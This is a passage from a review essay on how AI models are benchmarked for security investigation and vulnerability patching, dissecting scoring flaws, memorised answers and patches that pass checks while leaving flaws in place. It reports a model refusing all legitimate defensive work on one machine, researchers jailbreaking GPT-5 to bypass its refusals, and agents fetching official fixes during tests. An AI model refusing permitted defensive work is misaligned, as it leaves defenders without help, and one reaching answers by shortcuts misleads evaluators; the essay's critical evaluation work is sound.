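Some of the gap comes from the marking. Jajodia and colleagues' 25 cases have about nine questions each. A model with an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly would complete a nine-question case about 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in an average case correctly and completed 32% of the cases, presumably more than 17% because its errors were concentrated in the harder cases. An analyst who checks each step could make good use of a model that is right 82% of the time, but the 32% completion rate is more relevant to a SOC that closes cases without checking the model's answers.

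To pass the test set by Chona and colleagues, a model must find at least half the malicious events in every tactic. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an intrusion, such as stealing passwords, as listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark in 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models in none. If both results count events in the same way, those five tactics can contain no more than about 8% of all the malicious events, because otherwise the overall score would be higher than 3.8%. A few tactics that generate huge numbers of events therefore seem to dominate the average. A human analyst who noticed an intruder scanning the network would probably report the scan once, without listing the time of every record it left. The 3.8% may therefore understate how much of the attacks the model detected, but falling short on eight tactics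 is still a poor result.

Accounts of the same runs can also give very different impressions of a model. Simbian, a security company whose chief executive is one of the benchmark's three authors, later reported results for eleven models. According to Black Hat MEA, Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events in these runs and had a separate "coverage" score of 0.46. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports the coverage score as "averaging 46% success".

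Marking can also be too generous. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, split each log into chunks of up to 400 lines and counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any chunk of that log. All five models caught all five attacks in one part of the test, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks (80%). A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time, because even the shortest attack log filled three chunks. Gemini's perfect detection rate is therefore almost no evidence of skill. GPT-5 flagged only 12 of the harmless chunks, so its perfect rate is much stronger evidence, although five attacks is a small sample.

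All 23 models in Wang and colleagues' test scored lower on planning repairs than on detection. The gap was widest for GPT-5.5, which scored 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. The plans were more often incomplete than wrong. A typical plan included stopping the malicious process and deleting its file, but omitted changing the stolen passwords or checking that the machine still worked as intended afterwards. No model completely detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines.

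### Alert parroting and the 97% figure

A model can judge an alert correctly without investigating it. Suppose a login with an employee's password from an unusual country triggers an alert. The model rephrases the alert and concludes that the password has been stolen. Begimher and colleagues call this "alert parroting". A model could do it quite successfully by learning which kinds of alert are usually real. But its report wouldn't help anyone remove the intruder, because it wouldn't identify which files the intruder had copied or which other accounts were affected.

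To test for parroting, security engineers listed the findings they would expect from a thorough investigation of each case. They labelled a finding novel if it was absent from the alert and the agent had to query a tool to discover it. The AWS agent recovered 41.9% of the novel findings in real attacks, an average of 5.67 per case, so it was clearly doing more than parroting. But it got 97.1% of the verdicts right while missing over half of these findings.

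Several of the published figures don't add up. Begimher and colleagues combine the detection rate, *D*, and the share of false alarms that the agent dismisses, *R*, into a single score. They want detection to carry nine times as much weight as dismissal, and print the formula as:

score = 10*DR* / (9*D* + *R*)

With *D* = 0.971 and *R* = 0.734, the printed formula gives about 0.75, but the paper reports 0.942. As printed, the formula puts the extra weight on dismissal. Swapping *D* and *R* in the denominator gives about 0.94 and also reproduces the paper's score of 0.86 for human analysts. This looks like a misprint that doesn't affect the comparison.

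The second discrepancy, which matters more, is in the share of false alarms that the agent dismissed. The reported figure is 73.4%, which would leave 85 of 319 wrongly flagged, but the rates for the test's four attack categories imply that 100 were wrongly flagged and about 69% dismissed. Begimher and colleagues say that human analysts dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, so the reported figure is within the human range and the implied one is just below it. In the category for malicious files, the agent dismissed only 47.8%. CloudTrail doesn't record what happens inside a machine, so the agent often lacked the evidence to clear a harmless file.

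The figures for novel findings have similar problems. The overall score is 41.9%, the same as the best category's score, although the other three categories scored lower. Weighting the categories by their number of cases gives about 34%. The agent also reportedly made at least five novel findings in 68.4% of cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. The 97.1% detection rate is consistent with the category figures.

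Even so, the detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The 794 cases are variations on 129 incident patterns, so they provide less evidence than 794 independent incidents would. About 60% are real attacks, a much higher share than on most networks. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human detection rate of 85–90% comes from SOC records, not from analysts working on the same cases.

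AWS staff wrote the cases from AWS's incident records, built the agent and marked its work. They tested no other agent and had not released the cases when they published the results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had tuned the agent on similar incidents or whether a simpler system would have done as well. Until someone else runs the test, the 97.1% is best treated as a company's report on its own product, though a more detailed one than most.

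Chona and colleagues have the opposite interest. Simbian sells AI agents for security operations and, according to Black Hat MEA, argues that models lack a harness that structures the investigation. Low scores for models without such a harness help Simbian sell one. This interest may have influenced the choice of such a demanding task and pass mark, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. The runs date from April 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 3.8% shouldn't be taken as the current limit.

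Anand and colleagues' results are less open to this suspicion. Three of the seven authors work at Google, but Google's models raised the most false alarms when judging whether a log showed an attack.

### Answers that a model may remember

BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, so its questions and answers may well be in the models' training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by testing the models without the logs or any other tool. In one version of the check they gave the model only the question, and in the other they also gave it the official answers to earlier questions.

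| Model | Question only | No tools, earlier answers given | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing the logs, so its 93.9% with them doesn't show whether it could have found those answers by investigating. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly lower than Opus with the logs and far lower without them, so its 88.4% is better evidence of an ability to investigate. The check is imperfect because some answers may be easy to guess from the question, and a model that scores badly without tools may just be less willing to guess. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that public tests need checks like these before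 anyone treats the scores as a measure of skill.

Jajodia and colleagues also used public material from training sites for security analysts and tried to disguise it. They reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and people, and renamed the files. They also rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, instead of asking which address had scanned the network, they asked whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from which address.

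Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on cases published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 60% of 68 new questions about network traffic, compared with about 69% in the benchmark's own network cases. GPT-4o's score fell from 51% on the benchmark cases to 37% on the new ones. In a separate set of new cases, GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions, or 85%, close to its 88% in the benchmark. The researchers infer that memorised answers had little effect. That seems plausible for GPT-5, although 20 questions are too few to confirm it. The two older models' lower scores on new cases could mean that they remembered some of the benchmark or that the new cases were harder.

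### Using models to mark other models

Most investigations end in a written report, which is slow for people to mark. Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges to mark reports against 280 specific checkpoints. Any two judges gave the same mark on 72–75% of the checkpoints. A human expert then marked ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks, and the expert's marks had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. All three judges were also among the models being tested, but none noticeably favoured its own family. In Goel and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges favoured models that resembled them.

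Begimher and colleagues had less success using a model to decide whether the agent's findings matched the engineers' list, because people often disagreed with its decisions. They switched to a formula that measures how many words two statements share in the same order, and chose the cut-off that gave the best agreement with human markers, 91.3%. The formula takes little computation and always gives the same answer for the same pair of statements. However, it would treat "the attacker never opened the storage folder" as a close match for "the attacker opened the storage folder".

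The judges in Wang and colleagues' test probably did better because each checkpoint specified the evidence a report had to contain. But only one expert checked the judges' marks, and experts can disagree. When two engineers separately listed the novel findings for Begimher and colleagues' cases, their lists overlapped by 81% on average, so even a perfect judge's marks could depend on which engineer wrote the list.

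### Refusing legitimate defensive work

AI companies train their models to refuse to help attackers, but this training can also stop the models from helping defenders. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt to investigate one of the ten machines, which had been infected by a self-spreading software package. Wang and colleagues left that machine out of the model's average, which put the model first with 72.4%. Counting the machine as zero lowers the score to about 65% and moves the model to seventh place. A zero seems fairer to an organisation with that infection, since a refusal doesn't help it investigate.

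Refusals were less of a problem in BOTS. Kassianik and colleagues recorded them in 5 of 93 attempts by Claude Fable 5, 2 of 93 by Claude Opus 4.8, and none by the GPT models. An attempt with a refusal could still earn points if the model later answered correctly. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at a separate test of hacking skills, so its safeguards usually distinguished between attack and defence. But an incident responder may have to examine malware or reconstruct an exploit, and this kind of work is the hardest to distinguish from attack.

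GPT-5 at first refused some of Jajodia and colleagues' tasks as policy violations, so they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make it finish. Its results therefore show what it can do with its safeguards bypassed. A SOC that used the model without a jailbreak might get less out of it, and could hardly rely on one for incident response when the provider may block it at any time.

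### Repeat runs and misplaced confidence

The same model can give different answers to the same case. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks, and its scores typically varied by 1 to 3 percentage points. Verdicts on individual cases can change between runs even when the average score is stable. An agent that misses 14 of 475 attacks in every run might miss the same 14 each time or a different 14. Running it twice would catch many of the misses if they differ between runs, but none if they are the same.

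Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, keeping the randomness settings fixed. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks. The models used different commands to solve similar problems, and one wrong command early could ruin the rest of an investigation. Later questions often depended on earlier answers, so a model that failed to extract a malicious document from a traffic recording, for instance, couldn't answer any questions about what the document did.

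The largest changes were between two sets of runs that Kassianik and colleagues made with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's BOTS score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra's from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna's from 83.7% to 71.2%. Between the two sets, OpenAI had verified the account to give it wider access for security work, and Sol's score on the test of hacking skills rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't claim that verification caused the drop in defensive scores, because the dates differed and OpenAI may have changed something else about the service. Whatever the cause, a customer who had chosen a model because of its first score would have ended up with one that was noticeably worse at investigating intrusions but had the same name.

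Errors do less damage if a model's stated confidence shows which of its answers might be wrong. A model is well calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. With a well-calibrated model, a SOC could send the doubtful cases to a person and let the model handle the rest. Calibration gets little attention in these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues grade it together with honesty, as one of 52 capabilities.

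The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. GPT-5 answered about 15% of Jajodia and colleagues' questions wrongly and gave up on fewer than 1%, while GPT-4o answered 19% wrongly and gave up on 26%. GPT-5 is clearly the better investigator, but its failures are harder to notice because a wrong answer gives the analyst no sign that the model has failed. Black Hat MEA reports a similar problem in Simbian's runs, where each model could make 50 queries. Some models stopped before using them all, treating the investigation as finished, although none came close to finding everything. In a real incident, stopping early could leave the intruder in the system.

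### What improves the scores

Letting models work for longer did little to raise their scores in BOTS. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 percentage points from spending beyond $0.80 per question, compared with 18.8 points on the hacking test. GPT-5.5 gained more in BOTS, 6.9 points. The best-scoring models also searched less. Claude Opus 4.8 used its tools 603 times over the full BOTS run, while DeepSeek, with the higher limit, made nearly 5,000 tool calls and scored 20 points lower.

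Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an attacker can use extra attempts to recover from false starts, while a defender who has overlooked the crucial field in a log often runs more searches in the wrong place. The attacker also gets clearer feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But the models may have had little room to improve in BOTS, where many already scored above 80% and some had memorised answers. Repeating the experiment on Chona and colleagues' test would be useful, because there is far more room to improve there. In Simbian's runs, using a more expensive model did help. Claude Opus 4.6, at $17.98 per run, found about three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.19.

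Better instructions seem more promising. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written procedure that was based on the routines of a professional incident-response team and contained no information about the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for planning their removal rose from 49% to 75%. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. These gains suggest that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't search systematically. This supports Simbian's argument about harnesses, although Simbian has a product to sell.

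The procedure sometimes made detection worse. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, lost 12 percentage points on one machine and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues think the model worked through the procedure's categories and then stopped, missing traces that didn't fit any of them. An attacker who knew the procedure could presumably hide things in places it doesn't cover.

Even without help, the models did much better than the conventional pattern-matching scanner that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The scanner scored 43.6% on the intruder's files, processes and addresses and 2.1% on persistence mechanisms, while the weakest of the 23 models scored 61.5% and 38.4% respectively. An organisation that relies on such a scanner could therefore gain a lot from using a model, even one that misses much of an intrusion.

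### Moving to an unfamiliar network

A benchmark score is useful to a security team only if the model performs similarly on the team's own network. Networks record the same events in different ways, and a model that reads one kind of log well may struggle with another. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing out the same eleven events, five malicious ones from a simulated ransomware attack and six harmless ones, in three log formats. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep the facts about an event together, while osquery puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, which the reader has to link by an identification number.

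Most of the experiment used two simple rule-based agents. Both detected all five malicious events in every format. But one couldn't link the separate rows in osquery, and correctly named the responsible program or machine for only three of the five events. A responder who relied on it would know that an attack was under way but might not know which program to stop. The other agent could link the rows and named all five correctly, which confirms that the osquery data contained the evidence needed.

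Barbieri and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same events. It detected all five in the Elastic and Splunk formats but only one in osquery. This was a single run on a tiny example, which they present as a demonstration that their method works with a real model. It is too little evidence to conclude that Claude can't read osquery logs, but a team that had tested the model only on Splunk data would have missed the problem.

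In a larger test, Anand and colleagues found that the effect of log format differed between models. They asked each model to find persistence mechanisms in ten logs, five of which contained one. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five in the original logs and raised no false alarms, but when given a condensed version it found four and raised eight false alarms. GPT-5 mini did better with the condensed version, where it found four instead of two and raised one false alarm. Rewording the instructions also helped some models and harmed others.

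For this reason, Anand and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank models without trying different formats and instructions. A security team would do better to stage its own attacks and use its own logs to test the whole system it intends to deploy. This takes more work than reading a leaderboard, but the team would know which attacks it had staged and could count how many the system missed. It could also use new attacks for each test, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers.

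## Tests of finding and repairing software flaws

A claim about a software flaw is usually easier to check than a claim about an intrusion, because a tester can run the program. For example, a tester can check a model's claim that a certain file will crash a video player by opening the file in that player. Checking a repair is much harder. Several studies from 2026 found that many patches that pass the usual checks leave the flaw in place or break something that used to work.

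### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

Suppose a theatre's booking program contains this function:

```
save_booking(adults, children):
    list = reserve_space(adults)
    write_names(list, adults + children)
```

The program reserves memory for the adults' names, then writes the children's names as well. This may go unnoticed in normal use, because the extra names may overwrite memory that nothing else needs. A model that reads the code might flag a possible overflow, but that claim has not yet been tested.

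To confirm a suspected flaw, the model or a fuzzer looks for an input that triggers it, which security researchers call a proof of concept. For example, a booking for two adults and three children writes five names into space for two, and a sanitiser stops the program and reports where the overflow happened.

The model then writes a patch. A tester rebuilds the program, runs the proof of concept again, and runs the project's existing tests (regression tests) to see whether the patch has broken anything else. This patch could pass all of those checks:

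```
save_booking(adults, children):
    if children > adults: reject the booking
    list = reserve_space(adults)
    write_names(list, adults + children)
```

The patched program rejects a booking for two adults and three children, so that booking no longer crashes it. It also passes the theatre's old tests if they only cover bookings without children. But a booking for two adults and one child still overflows the list, so an attacker only has to change one number. The patch also turns away a teacher with ten pupils. The right fix is to reserve space in the list for both adults and children.

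One crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists, whatever any model thinks of the code. A second model's agreement would be weaker evidence, since author and reviewer may share blind spots. A complete repair is a claim about every possible input:

- The flaw exists if there is some input *x* on which the program misbehaves.
- The repair is complete if there is no input *x* on which the patched program misbehaves in that way, and every legitimate input gives the result that the program's owners want.

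A single failed test can show that a patch is incomplete, but any number of passed tests cannot rule this out, because nobody can run every input and the software's owners may never have written down what they want it to do.

Reproducing a crash doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything from it, and some serious flaws never cause a crash, such as one that shows a booking site's customers each other's addresses. Failure to reproduce a flaw is also weak evidence that the flaw isn't there. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a competition for automated repair systems, describes a flaw that caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once threw away valid proofs of it.

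### How well models judge code

Older language models were poor at judging code without running it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which a code model had an F1 score of 68% on a widely used benchmark. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. After Ding and colleagues removed duplicated and mislabelled samples, the score fell to about 3%. The leading models of the time did little better than chance.

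Ghanem also cites Ullah and colleagues, who found that eight models could give different verdicts on the same code. Trivial renaming flipped GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in about one in four. Renaming a variable doesn't change how safe code is, so GPT-4 was relying partly on features unrelated to security.

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that models' overall detection and repair rates rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes a harder test from depthfirst, a company that sells security agents. The test contains 910 known flaws in 253 snapshots of open-source software, and more than half of the flaws require reasoning across at least three subsystems. To limit memorised answers, depthfirst keeps the scored examples private and removed any in which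 a model cited the flaw's catalogue number. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were strong at finding flaws, but no model's recall is above about 70% on the published chart.

Models that found more flaws also tended to have lower precision. depthfirst explains that the stronger models report more, and that many of their reports depend on unlikely conditions or are wrong about what an attacker controls. One model correctly determined that a web framework keeps a single cache per process, then reported that one application could receive another's private pages. It never verified that two applications would really share a process, which a working attack would have demonstrated.

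The precision figures are estimates, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. depthfirst assumes that a file in a popular project has no further flaws if nobody has reported one in the nine months after a fix. Its researchers reviewed the unexpected findings by hand, which changed the measured precision by less than 5%.

Asking a model whether a repair has worked is also unreliable. In depthfirst's test, models became worse at recognising that a patch had removed a known flaw when they were run at higher reasoning settings. They reasoned at length about the old flaw and concluded that the code must still be flawed.

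Neither of these newer tests repeats the renaming experiment. The closest comparison is *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which renamed variables and restructured the code around each flaw before asking AI agents to repair it. The three best agents still stopped more than 97% of the original crashes. This suggests that renaming affects current models much less, although the agents had a crash report to guide them and didn't have to judge the code unaided.

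### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for flaws and patching them, with no human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. According to Zhang and colleagues, each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

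MeriTalk reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in the real software and supplied viable patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unknown flaws, 12 of them patched. Ghanem, citing DARPA's results, gives an average cost of about $152 per task. A task could involve several flaws or none, so this isn't the cost of repairing one flaw.

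Published percentages for the same result differ because sources divide by different totals. Of the 63 planted flaws, 54 (86%) were found and 43 (68%) were patched. The patched flaws are 80% of those found, although Ghanem gives that share as 68%. Cybersecurity Dive reports 77% found and 61% patched because it counts 70 planted flaws.

A patch counted only if the program kept its functions and no longer crashed on any known input for that flaw. The organisers pooled the inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail on another team's. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the team that finished second, notes that competitors could use their inputs to defeat each other's patches. This checks a patch much better than a single proof of concept does, but a faulty patch could still pass if no team had found an input that exposed the fault.

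Zhang and colleagues also had security experts read the patches. They put the share of correct patches at 83.8% for the winner, Team Atlanta, and 79.2% for Trail of Bits. They also gave the planted flaws and their proofs of concept to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simpler patching agent, both using models from 2025. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%), although all had passed every automatic check. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A common mistake with infinite loops was to limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

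Reproducing a flaw before patching it probably helped. Team Atlanta reports 91% accuracy for its submissions, which it backed with proofs of concept, and 44% for Theori, a rival that also submitted patches without them. Three of the patches Theori submitted without proofs were correct. But Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so the missing proofs can't explain the whole gap.

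When organisers plant the flaws for a test, they know how many there are and can count the misses, and a model can't have memorised a fix for a new flaw. However, the organisers also decide how hard the flaws are. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, could find 34 of the 63. The organisers had made some easy to find on purpose, to test patching, and some were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that a patch could delete. They also left five projects out of the scoring because these had no ready-made way for a fuzzer to feed them inputs.

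The 86% therefore doesn't measure the share of unknown flaws in ordinary software that these systems would find. The real flaws they found are better evidence that the systems are useful, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

The final also tested whether the systems could keep running. Preparing one program, Wireshark, took about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably stopped Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems partway through. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, partly because its system kept working.

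### Patches that stop the crash and leave the flaw

Developers who fix a flaw often add a test of how the program should behave afterwards. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests can capture the flaw's real cause and how best to fix it. Le, Shi and Xing (October 2026), two of whom worked on that paper, later used such tests in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 projects, hid the developers' new tests from the models, and ran those tests on the models' patches.

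Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases, and 94.6% of its patches passed the old regression tests. Only 60.7% passed the developers' new tests, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed a test that the developers considered part of the fix. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, did worse on both measures, stopping 77.7% of crashes and passing the new tests in 43.8% of cases.

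One of the bugs was in PHP, a programming language for websites. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on one unusual combination of endpoints. The developers corrected the faulty type check. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch that raises an error unless both endpoints are text. That patch also stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept.

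The defensive patch prevents the unsafe memory access, so failing a developer's test doesn't always mean the program is still vulnerable. The 60.7% figure includes both changed behaviour and surviving flaws. The tests may also be too narrow, as Le and colleagues acknowledge.

Shen and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They chose 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs in which the cause of the flaw lay outside the functions named in the crash report. To check security, they used fuzzers to find more inputs that triggered the same flaw, typically a few dozen. To check behaviour, they ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a reference patch they had checked by hand. They also ran the project's own tests.

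OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks. Its patches prevented crashes on the extra crashing inputs in 81.7% of tasks and passed the behaviour checks in 70.9%, but did both in only 59.2%. The table compares Codex with other systems, including the open-source agent OpenHands and Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry in the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Test | System | Original crash stopped | Passed the fuller checks |
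|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |

OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the original crash nearly as often as Codex, but it did worse when patches had to pass every check. Across eleven systems, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% of tasks passed every check. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any system. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $15 per task increased its success rate only slightly, to 61.5%, and a $25 limit brought no further gain.

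The most common failure was a guard like the one in the theatre's booking program. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Shen and colleagues describe a similar case in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. The agent added a check where the crash happened but did not fix the compiler. Similar operations on other kinds of data still crashed, and some inputs that used to crash could now silently produce wrong answers.

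Le and colleagues call a patch that hides a flaw in this way "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. I would put this less strongly if the maintainers knew the patch was partial, since it at least blocks attackers who copy the published input. The patch becomes dangerous when the maintainers mark the flaw as fixed and stop investigating.

### How the test setup changes the score

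Some high scores depend heavily on memorisation. Shen and colleagues ran Codex on an older benchmark, *SEC-bench* (2025), which accepts any patch that stops one known crash, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks. But they classed 22% of its patches as probably memorised because they were so close to the developers' published fixes. For their own test, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code. The share of patches classed as probably memorised then fell to almost zero.

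Agents can also find an existing answer during the test. Le and colleagues saw one agent use web search to fetch the official fix, another find the right change in the project's history, and a third open a folder that contained the answer. Consulting the history was sensible, and a human developer would have done the same, but a score earned that way is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new flaw.

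Other problems made models look worse than they were. In one setup, Claude Code tried to consult a second model before each command, couldn't reach it, and waited about two minutes every time. In another case, an agent fixed the flaw correctly, but the test it wrote clashed with the developers' test file, so the scoring software recorded a failure.

Even ordinary instructions can affect a model's results. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ programs raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests that anyone buying a patching tool should ask what instructions it received in tests, whether it could reach the internet or the project's history, and whether a patch had to do more than stop the crash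 to count as a success.

### Six difficult flaws

The lowest success rates come from a study by 1Password, best known for its password manager. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in widely used software, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026. Hoodlet explains in an interview with Bressers (*Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, 2026) that academic tests often use flaws 6 to 18 months old, whose fixes may already be in the training data.

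A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The models wrote a patch in a single try, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored freely. Mierczuk and colleagues combined these three methods with nine prompts per flaw, some of which gave incomplete or false information about the cause or the fix. Each model made 20 attempts under each combination, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

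1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), as updated in October, gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, no mistaken change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

The models' patches succeeded 31% of the time when the models received only correct guidance and 15% of the time when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. A bad diagnosis therefore made a successful repair much less likely, which matters if one model diagnoses flaws and another repairs them. Even with only correct guidance, more than two thirds of patches failed.

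Many patches blocked only some of the routes to a flaw. Some changed how the program interpreted its input, or rejected valid requests along with malicious ones. Others replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones, which an attacker can bypass with a harmful input that isn't on the list.

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. In one case, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, had passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often wrote patches to neutralise dangerous characters in the input, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Such a patch may stop the known attack, but it leaves the dangerous component in place for anyone who finds another way to reach it.

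1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page says that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying that 17% of the successful patches did, which would be about 4% of the total. The first version is almost certainly right, because removing a little over a third of the 26.0% of patches that succeeded leaves about 17%.

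The thousands of attempts covered only six flaws. Mierczuk and colleagues chose flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, and success varied considerably between them. The 26% success rate is therefore a poor estimate for everyday bugs. It also includes attempts with deliberately misleading prompts, so the 31% rate is a fairer measure of what the models can do with good information. Critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back, and the company accepts that this is possible.

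The grading is another weakness. The two models marked every patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the marks and sent disagreements to people for review. If both models missed the same fault, the reviewers might not have caught it, and the true success rate would then be lower than reported. The models could also have marked down a sound patch because it differed from the official one.

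1Password stands to gain from a striking result, since this was its new research team's first project. But its main business is managing passwords and access, so it has less at stake than a company testing its own patching agent. It has also released all 6,480 patches, so others can check how they were marked.

### Checking repairs more thoroughly

An attempt in 1Password's study cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $8 to $11 per good patch, which is cheap. Working out which patch in about four is good costs more. Anthropic told 1Password that checks should rely on running the program rather than reading the code, and that experts should still make the final decision.

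Testing patched programs on more inputs helps catch incorrect patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the Shellphish team fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and Zhang and colleagues found no incorrect patches among its submissions. They caution that the team also filtered its patches strictly and may have attempted easier flaws.

Comparing a program's output before and after a patch catches another kind of mistake. When Shen and colleagues dropped their comparison with the reference patch, the average success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. They examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found that all 18 were wrong. Of the Codex patches that passed every check, 7.1% still left part of the cause unfixed. Excluding these would reduce Codex's success rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

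A maintainer facing a new flaw, however, has no reference patch. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable original, but this can't reveal mistakes on inputs that the original handled wrongly. With a sanitiser running, the theatre's original program stops on every booking that includes a child, so the tester has no correct result to compare with when the patched version turns away a teacher and ten pupils.

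## Tests of models that clean or screen inputs

Purifiers and guard models stand between an attacker and another AI system, so attackers have good reason to study how they work. In tests, many perform very well against old attacks but much worse against attacks designed specifically for them. The record is longest for images, where researchers have been building and breaking purifiers since about 2018.

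### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a generative model, best known for making pictures, that learns to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to images in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and train the model to undo each step. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used such a model to build DiffPure, a purifier that adds only some of the noise to an input and then removes it.

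If *x* is the incoming image, the first stage produces:

noisy image = √α × *x* + √(1 − α) × random noise

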